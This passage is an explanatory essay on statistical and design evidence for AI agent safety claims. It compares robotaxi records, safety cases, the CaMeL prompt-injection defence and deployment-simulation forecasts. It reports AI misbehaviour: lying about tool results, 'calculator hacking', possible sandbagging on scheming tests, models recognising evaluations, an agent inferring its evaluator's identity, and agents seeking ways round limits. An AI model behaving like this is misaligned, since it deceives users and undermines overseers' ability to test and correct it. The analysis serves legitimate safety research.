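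Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The advantage has lasted as Waymo's mileage has grown. An early comparison, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises, found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles.

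These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they operate. The institute's president said the cars are safer "on a limited scale". Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads, and the human figures leave out freeways. The record therefore provides little evidence about the cars' safety on icy country roads. According to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026), the institute also found the federal monitoring system inadequate for tracking a large expansion.

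Safety is still hardest to show for deaths. Waymo (2026) had reported about 220 million miles through the end of March and was adding roughly 50 million a quarter. At that pace, it would reach 580 million miles in about a year and a half but would need more than 50 years to reach 11 billion.

### When the log leaves out the kind of failure

A large record can still lack details that an assessor needs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor inside a self-driving car. At each decision, the monitor either allows the planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. A coarse log records that the monitor failed but not which kind of failure occurred.

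The missing detail makes no difference if there are no failures, but it can make an enormous difference after one. Salako and Muhammad again use conservative Bayesian inference, with its least favourable prior. An assessor may have good grounds to think that the monitor rarely fails, but no evidence about which kind of failure is more common. She then cannot exclude the possibility that a good monitor never misses a danger and that all its rare failures are needless interventions. If she learns that the monitor missed a danger, the least favourable reading is that it is not a good monitor, and no number of later successes can restore her confidence.

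With the coarse log, she knows only that the monitor failed once. Even a good monitor would fail occasionally, so her calculated confidence falls and then recovers as successes accumulate. She ends up more optimistic with less information, even though she used a method designed to be cautious.

Her confidence can recover with the detailed log if she can show that each kind of failure has at least some tiny minimum probability. But in one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, this takes about 10 trillion further successes, roughly a thousand times as many as she would estimate from the coarse log. When the kind of failure is unknown, they recommend repeating the calculation for every possibility and using the lowest confidence.

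Their numbers are illustrative and concern one component, not a whole car. The same problem arises if a refund log records both a payment to the wrong person and a wrongly refused refund as "error". Salako and Muhammad also point out that when someone intervenes, we can't observe what would have happened otherwise. If a retailer's staff block a payment, the retailer has to work out afterwards whether the payment would have been wrong.

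They also warn that if failures come in spells, a long run without failure may mean only that conditions stayed easy. In an example where the assessor has some doubt that outcomes are independent, her guaranteed confidence rises at first as the run gets longer, but eventually falls towards zero. This is a good argument for seeking varied conditions as well as a large amount of use.

### What developers have published about agents in use

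The published records of agents are much less detailed than Waymo's. Anthropic's study is among the most detailed, and it uses two sources that leave out different information.

| Source | What Anthropic logged | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Its public interface, through which thousands of customers run their own agents; 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls | Each action with its immediate context | Which actions belonged to the same task; whether an action was real or simulated; any human review further on |
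| Claude Code; samples of about 500,000 sessions, turns or interruptions | Whole sessions, including how long the agent worked and when users stepped in | Work in other products, and most work outside software |

About 80% of the tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Anthropic warns that these figures probably overstate human involvement. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in this sample.

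The record is large but not very varied. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic left out groups of actions that too few customers performed, but unfamiliar failures are most likely to occur in unusual uses. Several of the riskiest groups looked like security tests rather than real work.

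Most importantly, the study does not measure harm. Claude rated each action's risk from 1 to 10, based on how bad the consequences could be if something went wrong. Nobody checked whether anything did go wrong, and Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying records for privacy reasons. A later Anthropic study covers a good spread of users, with about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, but it is also about how people use a coding agent.

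Public lists of AI incidents have the opposite gap, because they record failures but not how much people used the system. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows how hard it is to combine incident counts with usage data. Dividing the self-driving incidents in one database by miles driven gave 1.67 per million miles, close to the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. But the incidents included near misses and software faults and came from several places, while the miles came only from California.

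### Who bears the risk while the record grows

Critics object that relying on wide use to show safety makes the public test subjects. If the true failure rate is r, the 3/r trials needed to rule out that rate will produce three failures on average. For cars only as safe as human drivers, that means an average of three deaths in 275 million miles, and some of those killed might be pedestrians who never agreed to take part.

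Defenders reply that human drivers would have killed three people over the same distance, so the cars would have added no deaths. They also point out that waiting can cause harm. Kalra and Paddock note that failing to recognise a better system could needlessly prolong the risks from human drivers. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

This is a good reply when an agent takes over work with a known risk and people can recover from its failures. It is much weaker when an agent does something nobody did before, because there is no existing harm to compare it with. It fails for a disaster that must not happen even once, because the trials needed to rule out the disaster could cause it.

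An advocate of this view can answer that nobody should claim such a system is safe. The view is about what evidence a safety claim needs, so someone who holds it can support or oppose a release. Kalra and Paddock suggest that developers, insurers, governments and consumers share liability for pilots of self-driving cars. This would spread the costs more fairly, but only for harms that money can compensate for.

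### Failures that come to light late or never

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and the Australian government in September (SBS News, September 2026; The Straits Times, October 2026). An assessor who examined the agent's record in July would have found no sign of the incident.

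An agent's mistakes can be harder to detect than a serious car crash. A crash damages vehicles and usually has a witness, and American regulators require operators of driverless cars to report it. When an agent opens the wrong file, the only trace may be a line in a log, and the file's owner may not notice.

Delays in discovering failures distort the failure rate most when use is growing quickly. If failures take two months to come to light and use doubles every three months, 37% of all use took place in the last two months, and nobody yet knows about its failures. Dividing the known failures by all use therefore makes the rate look 37% lower than it is. Some agents have grown faster. Anthropic says Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

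An assessor who knows the usual delay can correct for it by leaving out the most recent use, but that does not correct for failures that nobody ever finds. A year of 3.65 million refund requests without a known serious error gives an upper bound on the serious error rate of about 1 in 1.2 million if staff notice every such error. If they notice only one in 100, the bound is about 1 in 12,000.

Defenders of this view reply that developers can improve detection by checking random samples of logs, planting known errors and promptly reporting incidents to the people affected. They add that pilots miss failures too, and that laboratory tests cover only the failures the evaluator thought of. Both points are fair, but a poorly monitored record is still not safe to rely on. More use makes it look more precise without correcting for the failures that monitoring missed.

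### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

The objection about change is harder to answer. If the retailer updates its refund agent every two weeks, each version handles about 140,000 requests. Even if a version makes no errors, that is only enough to support an error rate of about 1 in 47,000, so no version lasts long enough to support a claim of 1 in 100,000. Self-driving cars have the same problem. Zhao notes that their software, maps and traffic conditions all change over time. A total of 271 million miles therefore combines miles driven by different systems in different conditions.

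Salako and Muhammad say that their own results apply only between significant updates. They also describe research on using the record from before a change when there are grounds to believe that the change was an improvement. A simple inequality shows what such grounds are worth. For any rate r,

P(new rate ≤ r) ≥ P(old rate ≤ r) + P(new version is no worse) − 1.

Suppose the retailer is 99% sure that the old version's error rate was at most 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. It can then be at least 89% sure that the new version also meets the limit. A longer record for the old version could raise this minimum to 90% but no further, because the retailer would still be only 90% sure that the new version is no worse.

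It can still save time. Starting from 89%, the conservative calculation used for the pilot requires 2,000 error-free requests to reach 98% confidence that the new version's error rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Starting from 50%, it requires about 4,300.

The retailer needs separate evidence that the new version is no worse. It could run both versions on the same past requests, a form of deployment simulation, and examine every difference. An unchanged product name does not show that behaviour is unchanged. Zhao cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

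How much of the old record still counts depends on what changed:

| Change | What the old record can still support | When to reopen the claim |
|---|---|---|
| New model | An estimate of how often each kind of request occurs, and a stock of requests to replay | Always |
| New tool or wider permissions | Very little about actions that were impossible before | Always, including for old tasks in which the agent could now use them |
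| Narrower permissions | Usually most of the claim, since the agent can do less harm | If the agent looks for ways round the new limit, as OpenAI's long-running model did |
| Reworded instructions or a new filter | Much of the claim, if both versions behave alike on past requests | If they behave differently, and always when an error could be grave |
| Fewer human checks | An estimate of the agent's own error rate, if the log includes the errors that staff caught | Always, and with the caught errors counted as failures |
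| New judge or new definition of failure | The same claim, once somebody has scored the old logs again | Until the new scores are ready |

Small changes also add up. If the retailer makes 20 updates and is 99% sure each time that the new version is no worse than the last, it can be only 80% sure that none of the updates made the system worse. It should therefore compare each version with the last one it fully assessed, as well as the previous one.

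A developer may also miss a change it did not make. Zhao points out that an agent's tools, memory and outside services can change while the model stays the same. Zhao suggests light monitoring of language-model services between fuller assessments. For the refund agent, that monitoring should cover changes at the payment provider.

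## The view that design and argument must carry the claim

If one error in a million refunds is tolerable, a retailer can hope to run its agent long enough to show that it meets the limit. For some systems, the tolerable error rate is so low that no feasible amount of running would show that they meet it. Some engineers conclude that a safety claim about such a system must rest partly on its design and on an argument that others can check. The strongest case for this comes from two 1993 papers on software for uses such as aircraft and nuclear reactors.

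### Failure rates that testing cannot reach

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait about 114 years. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is this low, they would need to test for about three times as long without seeing any failure.

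Requiring no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli use data from an experiment in which bug fixes reduced one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement once engineers had removed 23 bugs. By then the remaining bugs would show up so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

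They make an exception for a system that receives one input a day and can be tested in a tenth of a second per input, which would need only about 1.3 years of testing to meet the same requirement. Agents partly fit this exception because software is easy to copy, so many copies can be tested in parallel. Suppose a company gives its 1,000 employees an assistant that reads their email, 100 messages each a day, and will tolerate one leak of private mail in ten years. That is one leak in 365 million messages, so by the rule of three the assistant would have to process about 1.1 billion test messages without a leak, or 30 years of the company's mail. A thousand copies that each take five seconds per message could process that many in about two months.

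But somebody would have to write a billion varied messages that resemble real mail, including attacks nobody has tried yet, and recognise every leak. Agent testers therefore lack realistic cases and reliable scoring more than they lack time.

### How much knowledge of the design can add

Littlewood and Strigini ask whether other evidence can make up the difference. One candidate is a developer's record. If somebody with no earlier opinion learns that all of a team's last n products met their target, the probability that the next one will do so is

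(n + 1)/(n + 2).

After ten successes, the chance that the next product meets the target is 11/12, or 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that it misses. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

Combining a good record with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, but not a great deal more. In one example, an assessor wants to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. She has to be almost that confident before the test begins.

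The two papers support this section's view that testing cannot establish very low failure rates, but they don't show that design evidence can. Butler and Finelli say that this leaves engineers "in a terrible bind". Littlewood and Strigini recommend simple designs, small changes to trusted ones, and separate parts for the functions on which safety depends, but they don't expect these practices to justify a failure rate like one in a billion.

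Their most useful suggestion is to design the surrounding system so that the software needn't be so reliable. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry, under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needs its software to shut down the reactor once in ten years, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means one failed shutdown every 100,000 years on average. Separate safety mechanisms can reduce the risk further. An agent's owner can similarly remove the permissions that would make its mistakes dangerous.

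### A safety case for an agent that reads email

A safety case sets out a claim, the evidence for it and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They criticise one published AI safety case because it attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two.

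The company with the email assistant could write a small safety case. The assistant reads an employee's inbox and displays a daily summary, but it can't send email. The company would claim that over the next six months, across all 1,000 employees, this version has at most a 5% chance of causing private mail to reach an outsider. This matches the limit of one leak in ten years. To support the claim, the company would list the ways mail could get out and explain why each is closed or rarely leads to a leak.

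| Step in the argument | Rests on | Support | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant can't send email | Design | The mail server gives it read-only access | An administrator widens its access |
| It can't send data out another way | Design | Its sandbox connects only to the mail server and the model's provider | A flaw in the sandbox |
| Opening a summary sends nothing out | Design | The screen shows plain text and loads no images or links | A new display that loads images |
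| These restrictions work | Test | Engineers try to break each one and fail | A method they didn't try |
| Attackers can rarely plant a false instruction in a summary | Test | None of 300 staged attacks succeeds, so at most 1% do | Better attacks |
| Few attacks arrive, and employees rarely obey a false instruction | Assumption | At most 200 attacks in six months; employees obey at most one false instruction in 50 | A large campaign, or a more persuasive message |
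| The model's provider keeps the mail private | Assumption | A contract | A breach at the provider |
| There are no other routes | Assumption | The engineers' review of the system | Somebody connects the summaries to another agent |

An attacker could still hide text in an email that makes the summary tell an employee to send the payroll file to a "new auditor". The assistant would send nothing, but the employee might. On the figures in the table, the expected number of leaks by this route is at most

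200 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.04,

so the chance of a leak this way is at most about 4%.

For the remaining steps, Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious method, which is to count every broken assumption as a failure of the system:

P(leak) ≤ P(leak if the assumptions hold) + P(an assumption is false).

If the company is 99% sure that all the other steps will hold for six months, the total doubt is 4% + 1% = 5%, and the case only just supports the claim. A design that makes a leak impossible on paper can therefore justify no more confidence than the company has in its read-only access, sandbox and provider.

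The calculation also shows that the case is weakest on how often employees obey false instructions. If they obeyed one in 10 instead of one in 50, the limit for that route would rise from 4% to 20%. The company would learn more by studying how its employees react than by testing the read-only access again.

If the assistant could send email, a successful attack would no longer need an employee's help. The same 200 attacks could then cause up to two leaks in six months, 40 times the limit. To get the risk back to 4% by testing alone, the company would have to show that no more than 1 in 5,000 attacks succeeds. That would take 15,000 staged attacks without a leak, all as good as real criminals' attacks. The company probably couldn't carry out such a test, but it can reduce the risk by the same amount by removing the assistant's permission to send email.

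### What an architecture can guarantee

An assistant that can't send email is also less useful, so researchers have looked for designs that let an agent act safely on what it reads. This is hard because a language model receives its user's instructions and the text of an incoming email in the same form, and can't reliably distinguish which to follow.

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but is never given untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary software passes the quarantined model's results along under labels, so the privileged model can issue an instruction such as "send item 1 to the accountant" without receiving the contents of item 1.

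CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, develops this idea. Suppose a user asks an agent to forward the latest invoice from a supplier to the company's accountant:

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program, which finds the supplier's latest message, extracts the invoice, looks up the accountant's address and sends the invoice there.
2. A separate piece of software runs the program, and asks the quarantined model to extract the invoice from the message.
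3. That software records where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, it checks those records against rules that people wrote, and blocks the call or asks the user if a rule forbids it.

Whatever the supplier's message contains, it can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program without reading the message. It also can't redirect the invoice, because the address came from the company's own records. If a task took the address from an email, a rule could stop the agent from sending anything confidential there.

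This guarantee is a different kind of evidence from a test of three hundred staged attacks, which is a sample. The guarantee covers every possible wording of an attack, so nobody needs to know which wordings attackers will use. It still holds if the quarantined model is replaced, because it never relied on that model to resist attacks. A second company that builds the same controls correctly gets the same guarantee.

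The guarantee covers which actions the agent can take and where data can go, but not whether the content is correct. A planted sentence could still lead the quarantined model to extract the wrong amount or write a misleading summary. The privileged model could misinterpret an honest request, and a dishonest user could ask for something harmful. The rules may also have gaps. In SafeAudit's example of an agent that copied a payment link from the wrong email, a rule about the link's origin would have stopped the error, but only if someone had written that rule beforehand.

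Some useful tasks don't fit the design. If a user says "do whatever this email asks", the privileged model can't write the program in advance. The designer then has to refuse the task, ask the user to approve each step, or let untrusted text influence the plan and give up part of the guarantee.

The guarantee also applies to the design as described, which may differ from the software people install. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about mathematical proofs, which can contain mistakes or rest on a wrong description of the real system. Bridge builders cover such uncertainty by making the bridge stronger than the calculations require, but software rarely has an equivalent margin. Sandboxes have failed in practice. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says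 the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, adds monitoring, and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out.

### Whether more agents make a system safer

Engineers protect aircraft against hardware faults by installing several computers and taking a majority vote of their outputs. Agent developers often hope to get similar protection by giving the same task to several models.

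If a system takes the majority vote of three programs, it can fail when at least two of them fail on the same input. When each program fails on a fraction p of inputs and the failures are independent, the chance of this is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3p² when p is small. Butler and Finelli take p as one in a million and one input per second, which gives the system a failure probability of about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

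Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs to test whether the versions failed independently. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can test for independence when the versions are very reliable. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure.

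*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested voting with language models. The system looks up a chemical on the European Chemicals Agency's website, takes images of the page, and has a model read the official hazard statements from them. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the right set of statements. Each of three models was run ten times on the saved page for each of nine substances, and three of the 270 calls failed because of server errors.

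The table gives their estimated failure rates for a user who looks up a substance with several hazard statements in 80% of lookups, assuming the voting step itself fails one time in 1,000.

| Configuration | Failures in usable calls | Estimated failure rate, each call counted separately | Estimated failure rate, each substance counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% | 0.4% to 34% |
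| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% | 12% to 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 34% to 38% | 33% to 56% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6% to 6.2% | 4.8% to 41% |

When each call counts separately, the vote is clearly better than the two weaker models but no better than GPT-5-mini alone. On substances with several hazard statements, Gemini failed in about 10% of calls and Qwen in 43%. If those failures are independent, both models are wrong about 4% of the time, and Tunctürk and colleagues treat GPT-5-mini as outvoted in each such case. With two other models this weak, voting helps only if the best model fails more than about 8% of the time.

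If the voting step failed 5% of the time, the system's estimated failure rate would be 8.3% to 10.8%, about the same as Gemini's alone. Adding more models could not bring the rate below 5%, because every answer passes through the vote.

The experiment can't show whether the vote or GPT-5-mini is more reliable. The ranges reflect different reasonable starting assumptions but leave out the uncertainty from a small sample. Ten calls about the same substance amount to little more than one test. All seven of Gemini's failures, for example, came from one substance. Counting each substance once leaves nine observations, and the ranges for the vote and for GPT-5-mini then overlap almost completely. Even nine substances without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 28%. The researchers also chose the substances for convenience, so the sample may not represent what a chemist would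 look up.

In the experiment, the other models outvoted 36 of the 37 wrong answers from single models, and the vote failed once in 90 attempts. It failed after a call to Gemini was lost. Under the fallback rule, the two remaining models both had to agree, but one left out a hazard statement. The researchers' model of the system didn't include this rule. They also point out that voting can't correct an error made earlier in the process. If the system had saved the wrong chemical's page, all three models would have read the wrong page.

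They conclude that adding agents can make a reliability claim easier to defend without making the system more reliable. A company considering a vote among models should compare it with the best single model and test the voting step as carefully as the models.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this, and tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

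Six outside reviewers spent about one day a week for three months on this safety case and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026). They praised Google DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and naming some of its weaknesses, but found serious gaps.

The claim itself was vague. Google DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own thresholds, such as losses above $1 billion. They couldn't tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

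They also challenged the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and nobody needed stealth to release it. Their other example, a bad software update that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls short of their $1 billion threshold. Both cases show that a single change can cause enormous damage if it gets through the usual checks, but because they were accidents, they don't show that a model could do deliberate harm without stealth.

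The test results supported a narrower claim than the one Google DeepMind made. The reviewers judged the results moderate evidence that the model lacked the relevant abilities on the chosen tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in actual use. Google DeepMind hadn't ruled out that the model had deliberately done badly on the tests. The reviewers add that developers are working to improve some of the abilities the safety case assumes are absent, so the case should include the conditions that would make it invalid.

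Some of this criticism depends on the document's purpose. Barrett and colleagues couldn't establish whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on a release or had written it as research, and they applied the stricter standard of a release decision. Their review still shows a limit of the approach, because a safety case organises evidence, and this one depended largely on the kind of behavioural test whose limits had led people to look for design evidence.

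### Safety cases before training continues

Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers usually write a safety case at the end, to justify releasing a finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because test flights didn't crash.

OpenAI has since extended the idea to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.) OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because complex new behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

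*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language summary by 卜, describes the procedure. Another member of the team looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissenting report, which the people who run the training must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If a new problem might invalidate the case, OpenAI is to begin a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs.

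By November 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release.

### When the decision comes before the argument

A safety case, like a pilot, can be used to justify a decision that the developer has already made. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a document written to get a signature. Feakins and colleagues cite the researcher Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning and would rather they focused on collecting evidence.

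Littlewood and Strigini describe the same concern before AI, when the aviation industry had to deal with software whose failure rate nobody could demonstrate. The industry's standard dropped numerical requirements for software errors and required good practice and documentation instead, which Littlewood and Strigini considered far short of the assurance needed. The aircraft still had to meet very strict safety targets, but nobody could show that the software met them.

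OpenAI's procedure is a partial answer. Somebody must look for reasons to stop in order to write the dissenting report, and a veto lets one person act on them. But the dissenter and the senior reviewers all work for the company, and the reviewers include research leaders who may want the run to continue. OpenAI has paused training and held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra, so safety concerns do sometimes delay its plans. It hasn't said whether a safety case led to either decision.

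Outside review provides more independence. Barrett and colleagues tried to show that the system was not safe to use, and wrote three "counter-cases" against the main parts of the argument. One round took about four months of one person's work, which would be a small effort for a frontier model but a large one for a company that changes its agent every two weeks. Such a company could ask for a full review of the design and a shorter one for each update that doesn't change the design.

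The company with the email assistant could give its table to somebody with no stake in the launch and ask her to argue that private mail will leak. She would probably first challenge the claim that employees obey only one false instruction in 50, because the whole case depends on that figure and nobody has measured it.

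## Does behaviour in tests carry over to real use?

The safety case for the email assistant used the result of 300 staged attacks. That result supports the case only if the assistant reacts to real attacks as it did to the staged ones, and there are three reasons why it might not.

- The tasks may differ. The engineers may have written short attacks in English, while real ones arrive in other languages or deep inside long email threads.
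- The simulated environment may be unfaithful. In a test of the refund agent, a mock payment service might confirm every payment at once. If the real service sometimes times out after it has paid, an agent that tries again will pay twice.
- The model may recognise the test and behave differently because of it.

The probability of failure is Σ P(x) × F(x), where P(x) is the share of demands that are of kind x and F(x) is the chance of failure on such a demand. A test with the wrong tasks gets P(x) wrong or leaves out some kinds of demand. A test gets F(x) wrong if its environment differs from real use or the model recognises that it is being tested. Running more cases of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct any of these errors.

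### Biology questions and laboratory work

A randomised trial in biology shows how much test tasks and real tasks can differ. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialties. Such scores raised concerns that AI could help a novice do dangerous laboratory work.

That summer, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to spend eight weeks on basic laboratory tasks with either language models or the internet alone. The models seemed to help with some individual steps, but the researchers found no significant effect on how many people completed all three core tasks. The result, published in 2026, surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions.

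The benchmark tested whether a model could answer a well-posed question. In the laboratory, a novice also had to know what to ask, notice bad advice and carry out the work by hand.

The trial doesn't rule out that AI helps novices. It tested models from mid-2025, and four new frontier models came out while it ran. About 40% of participants never gave the model an image, though doing so might have helped with troubleshooting, so users with more practice could have benefited more.

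### Replaying past conversations with a new model

A developer can avoid inventing tasks by reusing those that people have already set. In deployment simulation, it replays real past conversations or tasks with a new model to predict how that model will behave after release. OpenAI published a large study of the method in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

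1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the definition of each kind of misbehaviour and the instructions for grading it. Count how often each occurs, and treat that rate as the forecast.
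5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step is rare in safety testing. A conventional benchmark score is not a definite prediction about use, so later events cannot show it to be wrong.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after OpenAI had removed identifying details. Another model graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about what a tool had returned. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, OpenAI's coding product and conversations with attached files, so the results cover only part of the traffic.

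The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and froze a new set of forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day, so they couldn't have fitted the forecasts to the results. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing against, and both corrections made their method look worse. They analysed the three earlier releases in hindsight.

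### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's hard-prompt tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover only disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. Across three changes of model, the rate of some kind of disallowed content in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the hard-prompt tests in seven (54%).

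Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the two methods differed in only five of them. The simulation was right in all five, which would happen by chance one time in 32 if each method were equally likely to be right when they differed. Three of the five concerned extremist content, where no model had failed the hard-prompt tests, so those tests predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard-prompt tests in 16.

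It was harder to predict the rates themselves. The table shows five of the 20 categories, in incidents per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool returned | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
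| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, whereas a forecast of no change would have missed a threefold rise. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted that the rate of calculator hacking would fall sharply, but it more than tripled, so their forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

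On average, the simulation scored no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, although it came closer in 11 of the 20 categories. Many rates barely changed between the two models, so the old rate was already a good prediction. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation came closer in eight of those. But a developer can't rely on this advantage, because it doesn't know before release which rates will change.

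To find the source of the errors, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from the period when it was in use. Because these tasks were up to date, any remaining gap between the replayed and real rates had to come mainly from the simulated environment. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated responses and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since corrected this difference, but have not yet shown that the correction works on a later release.

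Simulation is still likely to miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95% would take 30 million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the result to account for this, as the retailer did with its hard refund requests. But old conversations may contain nothing that would trigger a failure in the new model, especially if the new model has tools that the old one lacked.

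### Recognising a test and acting on it

Replayed conversations are also much harder to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was real use or an evaluation. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones. It usually relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it misclassified came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

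In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found the same ability in all 12 models they asked to distinguish tests from real use. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. Each company's newer models did better than its older ones.

An agent can also investigate its surroundings. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an OpenClaw agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and inferred a human operator's identity, despite countermeasures. Disguising the test better can't remove every clue. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give these models, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from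 the task alone.

But the ability to recognise a test does not show that a model behaves differently in one. A student who knows she is sitting an arithmetic exam still gets the same answer to 7 × 8. The detection figures also come from asking the model directly, which puts the idea of a test in front of it. During the work itself, GPT-5.2 raised the subject far less evenly:

| Source of the records | Recognised as a test when asked | Reasoned about how people were checking or grading it |
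|---|---|---|
| Tests for hidden scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on a task | 100% | 76% |
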